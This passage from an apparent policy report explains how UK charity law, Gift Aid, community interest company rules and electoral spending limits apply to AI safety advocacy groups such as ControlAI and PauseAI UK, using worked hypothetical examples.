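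The Commission also considered an Oxfam newspaper advert that called for an end to the blockade of Gaza. The advert was plainly political and its subject very divisive, but the Commission cleared it. Oxfam was doing relief work in Gaza, and its trustees reasonably believed the blockade caused poverty and restricted the aid they could deliver. The advert was clearly linked to Oxfam's purpose, whereas readers who saw the tweet by itself could easily misunderstand it.

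The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds went further in 2023, when it called named former ministers "liars" on X. The Commission found the tone inappropriate and noted that nobody at the right level had approved the posts. It closed the case in July 2024 after the charity apologised, held an independent investigation and changed its procedures.

The Charity Commission's *Charities and social media* says that any charity using social media should have a policy on who may post and who approves content. The Commission updated this guidance in April 2026, mainly to cover duties under the Online Safety Act, which can apply to a charity that runs an online forum. Staff and trustees may express political views on their personal accounts. Trustees need not monitor these accounts, but they should consider what to do if they learn that a personal post is harming the charity. A chief executive's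 posts carry the most risk, and AI safety charities often have leaders with large personal followings who comment on policy every day. These leaders should at least make clear that their opinions are personal.

### Campaigning with non-charities

A charity may join a coalition that includes non-charities. The Commission does not expect everything a large coalition does to fit every member's purposes. Trustees need to believe that taking part will further their own charity's purposes, and they may have to withdraw temporarily if the coalition does something the charity could not do itself.

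A charity that funds a joint campaign with a non-charity must make sure that its money is spent only on things within its own purposes. If an AI research charity gave £20,000 to the invented London group, which is not a charity, the group could spend it on a technical briefing for MPs. Spending it on adverts attacking a party leader would be what the Commission calls leakage of charitable funds. A written agreement on the permitted uses, with a report on the spending, would reduce the risk.

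A charity can also confuse the public by owning a campaigning company with a similar name. The Global Warming Policy Foundation, a charity that questions climate policy, owned a non-charitable campaigning company called the Global Warming Policy Forum, which changed its working name to Net Zero Watch in 2021. Complaints led to a Charity Commission case that took more than two years. The Commission looked for evidence that the charity was subsidising the company and found none, according to its *Regulator concludes case into climate change think tank following changes*. The Commission still approved of the trustees' plan to give up ownership. The charity also brought in outside review of its research and added links to sources that disagreed with it.

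### The Commission's powers and how often it uses them

The Commission usually responds to a breach with advice. It can make the advice formal under section 15(2) of the Charities Act 2011, as it did with Legatum and the IEA. Trustees do not have to follow formal advice, but the Commission may later treat ignoring it as misconduct or mismanagement.

Under section 75A of the Act, the Commission may issue and publish a warning over a breach of duty, after giving notice to the charity and its trustees. Trustees who deliberately misuse substantial funds for improper political activity may have to repay the money. In an extreme case, the Commission could remove an organisation from the register because it was in fact set up for a political purpose. None of the charities in the cases described here lost its registration.

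The best figures come from the Charity Commission's *General Election 2024 casework summary* (2024), which counts 34 new cases about campaigning and political activity in the six weeks before the election. These cases came from complaints, charities' own reports and the Commission's monitoring. The Commission rated 14 of them as higher risk, compared with 38 in the 2019 election period, and was also working on 12 complex cases that had begun earlier.

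About 170,000 charities were registered at the time. Withers' *Charity Commission has published its report on registration and casework figures* (2025) notes that the Commission opened 3,357 regulatory cases of all kinds in 2024. So the election cases made up about 1% of the total.

It is harder to tell how often the Commission acts outside election periods, because it publishes statements on individual cases only in exceptional cases and withdraws them after two years, according to its *Case concluding statements*. For a small AI charity, the investigation might well be a greater burden than the sanction. Twenty months passed between the Good Law Project's complaint about the IEA and the Commission's final letter.

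The Charity Commission may soon be able to disqualify trustees who promote violence or racial or religious hatred. The government began consulting on this proposal in October 2026, and the consultation closes on 22 December, as Civil Society's *Consultation on new Charity Commission powers to ban trustees opens* (2026) reports. NCVO, the main umbrella body for English charities, wants safeguards so that the Commission cannot use the power against legitimate campaigning. Ordinary argument about AI policy falls well outside the proposal as drafted.

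### Scotland and Northern Ireland

Scottish charity law explicitly bars an organisation from being a charity if it exists to be a political party or to advance one. OSCR's *Charities and campaigning on political issues* (2025) allows a charity to campaign for or against legislation if the campaign advances its charitable purposes, its governing document does not prevent the work, the charity is not advancing a political party, and the trustees can show that they are acting in the charity's interests.

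OSCR's guidance has no equivalent of the English limit on "continuing and sole" political activity, so a Scottish AI charity might defend a long campaign for a bill more easily than an English one. It would still need a purpose that Scottish law accepts as charitable, so the difference helps an existing charity more than a group founded only to obtain a ban. In joint campaigns, trustees must make sure that a non-charitable partner's links with a party or candidate do not compromise their charity's independence.

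Northern Ireland's rules are closer to those of England and Wales. Under the Charity Commission for Northern Ireland's *Guidance on Charities and Politics*, a charity cannot exist for a political purpose, but it may try to change the law through its activities if it follows the regulator's rules. The regulator thinks many charities, perhaps most, regularly do some political activity or campaigning.

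### Three actions by an AI research charity

Suppose an English charity with objects like Safe AI London's has tested AI systems for dangerous behaviour for five years, and the government publishes a consultation on licensing the most powerful systems. Responding would be political activity, because the charity would aim to influence policy, but it would be easy to justify. CC9 expressly allows charities to comment on proposed changes to the law. The charity would be using its own research on a subject within its safety object, and the work might take a few weeks of staff time. The trustees would need only a short record of their reasons. The response could recommend licensing, provided its claims about the risks were well founded.

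The charity may also ask MPs to back the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. A charity can support a bill in Parliament, brief members of either House and give its supporters material to send to their MPs. It can even ask for a ban, as the hunting campaign shows.

The trustees would have to explain more than they did for the consultation. They would have to show why this bill would protect the public better than other measures, and what the campaign could achieve if the bill failed, as most private members' bills do. Because a Labour MP introduced the bill, the charity should take care to approach MPs from the other main parties. It would also do better to rely on its safety object, since asking an MP to vote a particular way is not education.

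Finally, the trustees propose to stop all research and spend two years working only on the bill. This is much riskier, though CC9 does not rule it out automatically. The village charity could commit all its resources because it faced a specific decision by one council and had a long record of other work. The AI charity has a record too, but a private member's bill normally lapses if it has not passed by the end of the parliamentary session, which often lasts about a year. A two-year campaign would probably outlast the bill, and the trustees would then be working for a future bill with no obvious end date. The Commission could reasonably infer that the charity now existed to secure a ban.

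The trustees could improve their position by setting an end date, reviewing the decision every few months and committing money to resuming the research. They would be safer still if they kept a substantial research programme running throughout, because work on the bill would then never be the charity's only activity.

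## Why ControlAI and PauseAI UK are not charities

ControlAI and PauseAI UK spend most of their time on political work, which an English charity may do only to further a charitable purpose. PauseAI UK has given a reason for staying outside charity law, while ControlAI states its legal form without explaining it. The rule against charities having political purposes would be enough to explain both choices. Because they are not charities, both groups lose tax relief.

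### PauseAI UK's stated reason

PauseAI UK's purpose prevents it from registering as a charity. Its director, Joseph Miller, writes that the group does not currently have a registered charity because it engages in political activity, but that alone would not rule out registration, since charities may lobby MPs and organise marches.

*One year of PauseAI UK* describes two ways the group might succeed. In one, 10,000 dedicated volunteers become a dominant lobby on AI and push the government to introduce an AI bill. In the other, a million people march in Westminster after an AI disaster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a global pause. English charity law treats both outcomes as political aims because they are changes in law or government policy.

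In an appeal for donations, PauseAI UK says that it exists to turn public concern into "a focused political force". It also sees having its main policy demand in its name as a safeguard, because this makes the demand harder to weaken. A charity's trustees, however, must be able to drop a policy if they conclude that another would serve the charity's purpose better, and a group called PauseAI would find it very hard to stop asking for a pause.

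In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter, signed by more than 60 politicians, criticising Google DeepMind for failing to meet its own safety commitments. Pressing a company to keep its promises is not political activity under the Charity Commission's guidance, and such work would suit a charity. But PauseAI UK says it takes up such causes partly to gain influence and credibility, so the Commission would probably see the letter as part of the group's campaign for a pause.

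PauseAI UK's legal form is not entirely clear. Until recently the group was a division of PauseAI Global, the Dutch foundation, which paid its staff and other costs. An earlier version of PauseAI's legal page listed the British entity as PauseAI UK Ltd, incorporated in December 2023. CorpSignals' *Pauseai Uk Ltd*, a summary of company records, describes a company limited by guarantee with £557 in current assets and one director. That director is not among the four board members PauseAI UK names, so the group may now operate through a different entity.

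### ControlAI's likely reason

According to its *Privacy Policy*, ControlAI is the trading name of Secure Future Research Ltd. ControlAI describes this British organisation as a private company limited by guarantee and its American arm as a 501(c)(4), but doesn't explain either choice on the page where it says this. Its likely reason for not being a charity has to be inferred from its aims.

In an account of its first year or so of briefing lawmakers, ControlAI (2026) says its mission is to avert the extinction risks posed by superintelligence. It says this requires preventing the development of superintelligence, through national laws prohibiting it and international agreements modelled on those against nuclear weapons. It also invites MPs to table its bill. Although the mission sounds like saving lives, which is on the statutory list of charitable purposes, pursuing it through these legal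 changes puts ControlAI close to the anti-abortion body that the Charity Commission says it would refuse to register.

ControlAI's activities support the same conclusion. The results it reports for December 2024 to January 2026 include support from more than 110 UK lawmakers, two debates in the House of Lords, over 160,000 messages from constituents to British and American lawmakers, 18 media publications and 14 videos made with online creators. Almost all of this is lobbying or publicity for one policy. If ControlAI applied to register with a neutral purpose such as public safety, the Commission would look at this record and probably find that its real purpose was to secure a ban.

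ControlAI wants lawmakers to understand the danger of superintelligence so that they will prohibit it, and the court in the Southwood case refused to treat teaching of this kind as education. ControlAI could argue that a charity may raise awareness, which it describes as the necessary first step, but the ruling counts against that argument.

The Center for AI Policy, an American group that lobbied for laws against catastrophic AI risks, explained a similar choice to its donors. It said that being a 501(c)(4) let it influence policy more but meant that they could not deduct their gifts. ControlAI may well have reasoned the same way in both the US and the UK, though British law gave it less choice, because an English body that exists to obtain a ban cannot be a charity, while an American charity can lobby for one within limits.

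### What Gift Aid is worth

Suppose UK basic-rate taxpayers give £100,000 to a charity and all make Gift Aid declarations. The tax system treats the donations as what is left of £125,000 after 20% income tax. The charity reclaims the £25,000 of tax and has £125,000 to spend, at no extra cost to its donors.

If the same people give the same amount to a non-charitable company, it receives £100,000, which is £25,000 less than the charity.

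According to *Gift Aid*, a page for donors from the Oxford charity OCHS, a charity can reclaim 25p for every £1 given if the donor has paid at least as much income tax or capital gains tax that year as the charity reclaims. Charities therefore can't reclaim anything on gifts from people who pay no UK tax or on grants from foundations.

The invented London group receives £250,000 a year in small donations, on which a charity could reclaim up to £62,500 in Gift Aid. If the individual who gives £150,000 pays enough UK tax, a charity could reclaim another £37,500 on that gift. The total would be at most £100,000, a tenth of the group's budget. The American foundation's £600,000 would not qualify for Gift Aid even if the group were a charity.

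PauseAI UK has less money, but Gift Aid might matter more to it. It reported raising about £13,000 in two months from individual donors and members of its community. At that rate it would raise £78,000 a year, and Gift Aid could add up to £19,500, nearly a fifth of its annual costs of around £100,000. Gift Aid would add less if some donors live abroad or pay no tax.

ControlAI was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more, according to *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If those gifts come from American donors or from foundations, ControlAI loses little by being ineligible for Gift Aid. It would lose a significant amount if even one wealthy British donor gave, because the only limit on the relief is the tax the donor has paid.

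### Other costs

Charities also receive relief on business rates, the tax on commercial property, and pay no tax on most investment income that they spend on their charitable purposes. Legacies to charities are free of inheritance tax. A non-charitable company can accept a legacy, but the estate may first owe 40% tax on anything above its tax-free allowance.

Losing access to charitable grants can cost more than losing tax relief. Many British foundations fund only registered charities. Others will fund non-charities, but a foundation that is itself a charity must restrict its grant to work that furthers its own charitable purposes. A foundation that supports research, for example, could pay PauseAI UK to study how companies keep their safety commitments, but could not give it money to spend on whatever it thought most useful. PauseAI UK appealed for this kind of unrestricted funding to cover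 salaries and core costs when it had about three months of funds left.

A restricted grant can cover a share of rent and management costs in proportion to the work it funds. It can also free the recipient's own money for other uses. If the hypothetical London group already spends £50,000 a year on technical studies and a charity agrees to fund them, the group can spend its own £50,000 on lobbying instead. The charity has still paid only for research, but its trustees should ask whether the studies are balanced enough to count as research, and whether they as trustees would be comfortable with the public learning of the arrangement.

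Funders' attitudes may limit a group as much as its legal status does. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, American 501(c)(4) groups lack money because most private foundations and many other donors cannot easily give to them. A commenter replied that 501(c)(3) groups campaigning on AI also lack money, because few large funders like advocacy. If British funders feel the same way, becoming a charity would not solve PauseAI UK's funding problem.

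The effect of not being a charity on public trust is harder to measure. Donors to ControlAI or PauseAI UK have to rely mainly on company records and what the group chooses to publish, whereas a charity's donors can read its purposes on the Charity Commission's register and know that a regulator can investigate its trustees.

### What the groups gain

A non-charitable company can exist to obtain a ban and spend all its money on that aim indefinitely. Its directors do not have to show that its political work serves another purpose, and it may publish research that argues for one side. Charity law does not stop it from endorsing a candidate, though electoral law may apply. PauseAI UK does not endorse candidates, since it describes itself as strictly non-partisan.

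A group that is not a charity also has more choice over its board. Charity trustees are normally unpaid, and a charity needs specific authority to employ one of them. PauseAI UK's paid director sits on its board alongside three members who have never taken money for their PauseAI work. As a charity, the group could keep that arrangement only if its governing document allowed it or the Charity Commission consented.

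ControlAI's two arms can pass money between them more freely than a charity could. The German parliament's lobbying register (Bundestag, 2026) lists one donor to ControlAI's Washington office for February to December 2025. The donor, "Secure Future Research", whose name matches that of ControlAI's British company, gave between €110,001 and €120,000 for general use. An English charity could not have made an unrestricted gift to an American lobbying organisation, because it would have had to ensure that the money was spent only on charitable work.

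The same entry discloses a payment that British law would not normally have required either organisation to announce. Charities and ordinary companies in Britain generally do not have to publish their donors' names, so charitable status would not have guaranteed disclosure. The Institute of Economic Affairs, which is a charity, has faced a complaint about secretive funding. PauseAI UK accepts some donors who are known to its board but anonymous to the public.

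Charities have to publish more about their work than very small companies do. All but the smallest charities must file accounts and an annual report with the Commission, explaining in the report what they did for the public benefit. A very small company can file little more than a balance sheet. The 2025 accounts of PauseAI UK Ltd are three pages long and show £557 of current assets, from which an outsider cannot tell what the British campaign costs.

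Good Law Project explains in *Governance and funding* why it accepts these terms. It says that the rules for charities are very strict about political campaigning, and calls its own work "a political project". It is a non-profit company so that it can challenge the powerful "without one hand tied behind our back".

Unlike Miller, the Good Law Project gives both its purpose and its wish for freedom as reasons for not being a charity. This choice costs it up to £250,000 in Gift Aid for every £1 million that taxpayers donate, and almost all its money comes from people across the UK.

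The Good Law Project tries to earn trust in other ways. It has made commitments that company law does not require, in or alongside its articles of association (the company's governing rules). It has an asset lock, which keeps any surplus in the organisation instead of letting it go to members. It publishes its accounts and a code of conduct, pays its executive director no more than a backbench MP, and reports that its highest salary is 3.36 times its lowest. ControlAI and PauseAI UK could adopt all of these measures without becoming charities.

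### Community interest companies

A community interest company (CIC) is a limited company that must work for the benefit of a community. CICs have their own regulator and a compulsory asset lock. For a campaign to change the law, a CIC is a worse form than a charity, even though it might seem to suit a group that cannot be a charity but wants to show that it is not run for profit.

Under *The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005*, promoting or opposing changes to government policy or to any law, in Great Britain or elsewhere, does not count as benefiting the community, and neither does trying to influence voters. Political work is allowed if it is incidental to other activities that do benefit the community, provided those activities are not themselves incidental to the political work. For example, a company that trained hospital staff to cope with AI failures could answer a government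 consultation on the subject, but one that ran an occasional training day to support its campaign for a ban could not use the exception.

The rules for CICs are stricter than charity law in one respect. A CIC's political work has to remain incidental, whereas a charity may put all its resources into political activity for a time if that is the best way to further its purpose.

The regulator's *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, updated in April 2025, also excludes political campaigning organisations and their subsidiaries from CIC status, so ControlAI could not set up a CIC as a subsidiary. An independent CIC that existed to raise money for ControlAI would probably not qualify either, because the regulations treat support for a political campaigning organisation as political activity.

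A CIC gets no Gift Aid unless it becomes a charity. It must also file an annual report on how it has benefited the community and consulted the people it affects. It cannot turn back into an ordinary company, so its founders can only dissolve it or convert it into a charity. The invented London group would fail the test at the start, but it could still have an asset lock by writing one into the articles of an ordinary company, as the Good Law Project has done.

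### Pairing a charity with a campaigning company

Amnesty International UK and Greenpeace UK each combine a non-charitable company with a separate charitable trust. The company runs the campaigns, while the trust collects gifts that qualify for tax relief and funds charitable work such as research and education.

The London group's founders could copy this by setting up a charity to research AI safety and keeping the campaign for a ban in a company. Suppose £160,000 of the group's £400,000 in individual donations went to the charity, all of it from UK taxpayers, and the rest went to the company. The charity would reclaim £40,000 and have £200,000 for testing AI systems and publishing the results. The company would have £240,000 from individuals for briefing MPs and buying adverts, plus any grant the American foundation could give it.

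The company could quote the charity's findings, as anyone else could, but not decide what they would be. The charity's trustees would have to choose research for its own value and be ready to publish results that weakened the case for a ban. The board would also need enough independent trustees to outvote anyone who served on both boards. If the two bodies shared an office or staff, each would have to pay its proper share and keep records to prove it. Otherwise the charity would be subsidising the campaign, which the Charity Commission looked for when it examined the Global Warming Policy Foundation.

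Donors would also need to know which body they were paying. Someone who clicked on an advert for a ban and ended up giving to the charity might reasonably think the money would go towards campaigning for the ban. Separate donation pages and clearly different names would help.

Running two organisations means two boards and two sets of accounts. The invented group, with £1 million a year, could probably justify the expense for £40,000 of Gift Aid and access to charitable foundations. PauseAI UK probably could not, because it is much smaller and only gifts for its charitable work would earn relief, so it would gain well under £19,500. ControlAI is larger, but it would need to build up a programme of open-minded research or education, which it does not appear to have now. A charity that only published arguments for ControlAI's bill would have the same problem as ControlAI.

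### PauseAI's Dutch status

Stichting PauseAI, the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global, has held public-benefit (ANBI) status since it was founded on 13 February 2024. Its stated goal is to "mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI". PauseAI Global says the foundation plans to organise protests, train advocates, research policy measures and fund projects that share its goals in 2026. PauseAI UK cannot be a charity while it pursues much the same programme.

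The Netherlands and England apply different tests. An ANBI must have no profit motive, publish information about itself and devote at least 90% of its work to the public benefit. Dutch law has no equivalent of the English rule that a court cannot judge whether a change in the law would benefit the public. Several Dutch political parties have ANBI status, but a political party cannot be a charity under English law. Stichting PauseAI therefore had to show that reducing catastrophic risks from AI is in the public interest, which is much easier than showing that its protests were merely a means to a non-political end.

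The foundation accepts other restrictions in return. Its board members receive expenses but no pay, and it says it holds no more capital than it reasonably needs to continue its work. It publishes its policy plan, its board members' names and its pay policy, and has undertaken to publish an annual report within six months of its first financial year, which ran to the end of 2025. In principle, the public can learn more about PauseAI's Dutch foundation from these disclosures than about PauseAI UK Ltd from its three pages of accounts.

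ANBI status has also helped the British campaign indirectly, because Dutch donors could deduct their gifts to the foundation, which paid all of PauseAI UK's costs while the British group was one of its divisions. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the foundation could continue this funding only until the end of June 2026, after which the British group would have to find its own money.

British donors get no such deduction. The UK once gave tax relief on gifts to some public-benefit organisations in the EU. CMS's *Taxation of charity donations to EU public benefit organisations* explains that this relief ended in April 2024, and that by then it covered only organisations that had claimed the status before 15 March 2023. Stichting PauseAI was founded eleven months after that date, so it could not qualify.

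PauseAI suggests that UK donors give through the Charities Aid Foundation, a British charity that passes money to organisations abroad. Donors get tax relief because their gifts go to a British charity first. But the Charities Aid Foundation must spend its money on purposes that are charitable under English law, whatever the Dutch tax authority has decided. It could more easily justify a grant for PauseAI's public education than one for protests demanding a pause.

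## UK limits on campaign spending before elections

A campaign company that is not a charity may tell people how to vote, but electoral law limits how much it can spend on this and who can fund that spending. These rules also apply to a group that supports no party but asks voters to prefer candidates with a particular view, such as support for a ban on superintelligence.

The rules are in Part 6 of the *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000*. In 2014, the statute usually known as the Lobbying Act lowered the national spending limits and added a limit for each constituency. The Elections Act 2022 introduced a £10,000 registration threshold and a £700 spending limit for foreign campaigners. The Electoral Commission's *Non-party campaigner* (2023) is the statutory code of practice on Part 6. A campaigner charged with an offence has a defence if it followed the code when deciding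 whether its activity was regulated.

### Which spending counts

Spending can be regulated only if it is on one of five activities: publishing material for the public, canvassing or market research among the public, holding public rallies and events, organising press conferences and other media events, and transporting people to gain publicity. The list does not include meetings with ministers or MPs.

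The activity must also meet what the Commission calls the purpose test, which asks whether a reasonable person would think it was meant to influence how people vote at a coming election, whether for or against a party, for parties or candidates with a particular policy, or for some other category of candidate. The campaigner's own intention is not decisive, so spending by a group that sincerely wants to educate the public still counts if its adverts can also reasonably be seen as an attempt to sway votes.

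The Commission considers four factors together. A public campaign is unlikely to meet the test unless it contains a call to vote a certain way, though the call can be implicit. A tone that praises or criticises a party, or a policy the public closely associates with one, suggests an electoral aim. A campaign that starts shortly before polling day looks more like electioneering than one that has run for years. The Commission also asks how a reasonable person would see the activity as a whole.

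A Labour MP introduced the bill to ban superintelligence and a Labour government rejected the idea, so an advert for a ban would not currently make most voters think of a particular party. That could change if one party put a ban in its manifesto and campaigned on it. A group that had run the same adverts for years would still have a good argument that they were not about the election, but new adverts written after the manifesto came out would be at more risk of being treated as election campaigning.

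Spending on material, canvassing and events is regulated only if the activity is also aimed at the public. A rally counts only if anyone can attend, and material counts only if the public or a section of it can see it. Emails to members, or to people who have signed up to receive them, do not count, and the code sets no maximum size for the mailing list. A group could email 100,000 subscribers a list of candidates to vote for without any regulated spending, but posting the same list on its public website would probably count.

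Under the code, campaigners must count the cost of design, web hosting, photography and the data used to target voters, as well as the price of an advert. Unlike political parties, non-party campaigners must also count the staff time they spend on regulated activity, according to the Institute for Government's *How is election spending regulated in the UK?* Unpaid work by volunteers in their own time does not count, so the rules restrict a volunteer group such as PauseAI UK less than one that pays professional campaigners. A group must count the full value of anything it buys at a discount of more than 10% if the discount is worth more than £200 and is not commercially available to others.

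### The regulated period

For a general election, the regulated period is the 365 days ending on polling day, regardless of when the prime minister announces the election. For the election of 4 July 2024, it began on 6 July 2023, more than ten months before the announcement.

The next general election need not take place until August 2029, but if one were held early, the rules would apply to money campaigners had already spent. For an election in March 2027, for example, the regulated period would start in March 2026 and include the introduction of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026.

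Most campaigning from before the announcement would still fall outside the rules. It counts only if, at the time, people could reasonably have seen it as an attempt to influence votes at an upcoming election. A long-running campaign on an issue is unlikely to meet that test when no election is coming. Campaigning for another election can also count. An advert in April 2026 urging people to vote for council candidates who supported a ban would have met the purpose test because of that May's local elections, so its cost would count towards the general election too. In *Campaigning under electoral law*, the charity network Bond advises groups to record all their campaign spending in case of an unscheduled election.

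Elections to the devolved parliaments have their own periods and lower limits. The period for the Northern Ireland Assembly is normally four months. If the periods for a devolved election and a general election overlap, the Commission treats them as one combined period in that part of the UK.

### Who may spend, and who must register

Anyone in the world may spend up to £700 on regulated activity in Britain. To spend more, a campaigner must belong to one of the categories listed in section 88 of the Act. These include UK residents and registered electors, companies that are incorporated and carry on business in the UK, trade unions, charitable incorporated organisations, and unincorporated associations based in the UK.

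An overseas charity without a separate legal entity in Britain can therefore spend no more than £700, as the law firm Bates Wells explains in its summary of the limits. The Future of Life Institute, in California, and Stichting PauseAI, in the Netherlands, could not spend more than that on election adverts in Britain. A British company set up by either could register in its own right. The London group would be eligible to register because it is a company limited by guarantee with its staff and office in London.

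The one exception for people abroad is that an association made up entirely of British citizens on the register of overseas electors may spend up to £10,000. It cannot spend more because it cannot register.

An eligible campaigner must register with the Electoral Commission before its regulated spending passes £10,000 across the UK. A minister confirmed that figure in March 2026 in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Political Parties* (2026). An organisation that registers must appoint a "responsible person", who is legally responsible for its compliance.

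Before the 2022 Act, the registration thresholds were £20,000 in England and £10,000 in each of the other three nations. Those figures remain as reporting thresholds. A group that registers and declares that it expects to stay below them does not have to submit returns. It commits an offence if it then exceeds them without withdrawing the declaration.

### National, constituency and local limits

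A registered non-party campaigner has a separate spending limit in each part of the UK, based on what a political party may spend there. A party may spend £54,010 for each constituency it contests, according to *Election campaigns*, part of Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure. The campaigner's limit is 2% of the party maximum in England, and £20,000 plus 2% of the party maximum in each of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. These figures have applied since 1 January 2024.

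| Part of the UK | Constituencies | Current limit | Limit before 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 543 | £586,548.60 | £319,800 |
| Scotland | 57 | £81,571.40 | £55,400 |
| Wales | 32 | £54,566.40 | £44,000 |
| Northern Ireland | 18 | £39,443.60 | £30,800 |

The four current limits add up to £762,130, but a group can spend only £702,130 on a campaign spread evenly over the UK. Bates Wells gives the limit for a UK-wide campaign as "around £700,000", and the campaign group Best for Britain gives its own limit as £702,000 in *Tories raise election spending limits to inflation busting 35 million*. The Act divides the cost of a UK-wide campaign among the four nations according to their number of constituencies, so 543/650 of the cost counts towards England's limit, which is reached when the total is £702,130. The remaining £60,000 consists of the three extra sums of £20,000, and a group can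 use it only on campaigning confined to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.

The limit for any one constituency is 0.05% of the total that a party may spend across the UK. That total is 650 times £54,010, or £35,106,500, so the constituency limit is £17,553.25. Bates Wells gives £17,533.25, and Stone King (2024), another law firm, gives £17,533, but the statutory formula produces neither number. National adverts rarely come near this limit, because even £702,130 spread evenly is only £1,080.20 per constituency. The limit matters to a group that concentrates on marginal seats. If the London group targeted ten seats, it could spend at most £175,532.50 on them.

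A lower limit applies to targeted spending, which is spending on adverts that identify a single party and encourage people to vote for it. A group may spend only £58,654.86 on these adverts in England unless the party authorises more in writing. Campaigning against a party does not count as targeted spending, but the general limits still apply to it.

Campaigns for or against a particular candidate come under a different law, the Representation of the People Act 1983. At a parliamentary election, an outside campaigner can spend up to £700 on a candidate without written authority from the candidate's agent. This limit is separate from the £700 ceiling for foreign campaigners. The candidate limit covers a leaflet asking people in Bristol to vote for one named candidate, but not one asking them to vote for candidates who support a ban, which counts as general campaigning.

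### Joint campaigns

Two or more groups campaign jointly if they agree a plan with a common purpose, all intend to spend money on regulated activity under it, and at least one does. The total spent under the plan then counts towards each group's limit. Without this rule, a donor could set up ten organisations and spend ten times the limit.

The rule can also apply to small groups. Suppose the London group and three others together plan adverts asking people to vote for candidates who support a ban, and each spends £4,000. The full £16,000 counts towards each group's spending, so all four pass the £10,000 registration threshold. They can reduce the paperwork by choosing a lead campaigner, which registers and reports all the joint spending. The other three need not register if their other regulated spending stays low enough.

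AI safety groups already work together in ways that are unlikely to count as joint campaigning if no money is involved, such as signing the same open letter, lending a logo, speaking at another group's event and discussing shared interests. Giving money to another campaigner is a donation, not joint campaigning. Two groups are probably campaigning jointly if they agree which constituencies each will cover, or if one approves the other's leaflets.

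### Donor checks and returns

A registered campaigner may take money for regulated spending from permissible donors, who include individuals on a UK electoral register, companies incorporated and carrying on business in the UK, and several other kinds of UK organisation. A non-party campaigner must not take such money from a political party.

The campaigner must promptly check any donation worth more than £500 and, if an agent passes the money on, find out who the real donor is. It has 30 days to return a donation from an impermissible or unidentified source. Free services also count as donations, so an American agency that designed £5,000 of election adverts for free would be making an impermissible donation.

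According to the Electoral Commission's code, these checks apply only to donations given for regulated spending, not to money received for an organisation's general purposes. If the American foundation gave the London group £50,000 for election adverts, the group would have to send it back. But if the foundation gave its £600,000 to support the group's work in general, the donation rules would not apply, and the group could lawfully spend part of it on the same adverts. The group's position would be weaker if emails showed that both sides had the adverts in mind when they agreed the grant.

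The rules therefore stop a foreign organisation from spending more than £700 itself or openly funding a British group's election campaign, but foreign money can still reach that campaign. Bates Wells advises that the checks on regulated donations also apply outside the regulated period, so a group cannot avoid them by taking the money early.

A registered campaigner must submit a return of its spending and donations once it spends more than £20,000 in England or £10,000 in any other UK nation. A campaign spread evenly over the UK reaches the England threshold when its total spending is about £23,900. The return is due within three months of the end of the regulated period if the group spent up to £250,000. A group that spent more has six months but must include an auditor's report.

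From the fourth anniversary of a Parliament, registered campaigners above the reporting thresholds must report relevant donations every quarter. Between the dissolution of Parliament and polling day, they must also report any donation over £7,500 every week. Voters can therefore learn about large gifts for election campaigning before they vote, but not about general grants.

### Four acts by the London group

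Suppose the London group does four things in the last three months before a general election. Deciding how the rules apply to each requires judgment, based on the factors in the code.

The group begins by briefing MPs in private on the dangers of superintelligence. These briefings are not regulated spending, whatever they cost, because a private meeting is not one of the five activities, the public cannot attend, and the group is trying to influence how MPs vote in Parliament rather than how the public votes at the election. If the group filmed a briefing and used clips in public adverts, it would have to consider the adverts separately.

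The group's website also lists the MPs who have signed its statement on superintelligence. This list is material for the public, but it probably does not meet the purpose test if it has been there for years and contains no appeal to voters. If the group rearranged the names by constituency in the final weeks before an election, added the heading "Does your candidate care about your future?" and paid to promote the page, a reasonable person might well see an implicit call to vote for the signatories. The cost of the changes and the promotion would then count, but not the cost of the list in earlier years.

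Its scorecard grades every candidate from A to F on their answers to five questions about AI. This is probably regulated, because the group produced it for the election, it favours candidates with a particular policy, and voters have little use for it except in deciding how to vote. Even if the scorecard doesn't tell people how to vote, an F beside a candidate's name has much the same effect. Publishing all the candidates' answers in full, without grades, would be safer.

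The scorecard could easily take the group past the £10,000 registration threshold. If two employees spent a month on it, costing £8,000, and design and web work cost £3,000, the total would be £11,000. The group would have to register before passing the threshold, so it should estimate staff costs before starting work. If it also paid to promote one candidate's grade to voters in that candidate's constituency, the £700 local limit might apply.

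Finally, the group buys social media adverts with the text "Vote for candidates who have signed our statement". These contain an explicit call to vote, so all spending on them is regulated. This would be true even if the signatories came from five parties, because the purpose test covers promoting candidates who support a particular policy. If nearly all the signatories belonged to one party and the adverts used its colours or slogan, the lower limit for targeted spending could apply. The adverts would also need an imprint, and a charity would not be allowed to run them.

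If the group spent £120,000 on the adverts in addition to the scorecard, it would still be far below the national limit. It would have to register, report its spending within three months of polling day and check any donor who gave money for the adverts. It would be wise to pay for the adverts from the £250,000 it receives in small donations. The law would not require this if the American grant was for general purposes, but it would make it harder to accuse the group of using foreign money for the campaign.

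### The "chilling effect" objection

Charities and campaign groups objected to the 2014 Act before Parliament passed it. They said it would have a chilling effect, with groups giving up lawful campaigning for fear of breaking the rules. The Civil Society Commission's *Non-party campaigning ahead of elections* (2013) made recommendations on the bill's definition of non-party campaigning, registration thresholds, constituency limits and treatment of campaigns by coalitions.

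The objection is largely about uncertainty. A group can know its own intentions, but the purpose test depends on how a reasonable person would see its campaign. The group also has to apply the test for a year, often without knowing when the election will be. A cautious board might drop an advert rather than get legal advice on it.

Some evidence suggests that the Act discouraged campaigning. In a 2018 survey by the Sheila McKechnie Foundation, which trains campaigners, charities reported changing or dropping campaign work because of the Act. Some may have misunderstood the law and avoided work it did not restrict, but the Act would still have deterred them. The risk of a penalty was also real. In 2017 the Electoral Commission fined Greenpeace £30,000 for campaigning before the 2015 election without registering. Greenpeace had refused to register in protest at the Act.

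The Electoral Commission's *New guidance supports charities to campaign with confidence all year-round* counted 18 registered campaigners at the 2017 election, who spent about £2.5 million in total. The number may be small because the Act deterred groups, or because few wanted to influence votes in the first place. The spending limits do not seem to have restricted many groups in 2024. Among campaigners that reported spending £250,000 or less, 38 Degrees spent the most, at £206,700, and Greenpeace was fifth, at £95,851, according to the Electoral Commission's *First round of general election spending published*. Both could have spent several times as much without exceeding the limits.

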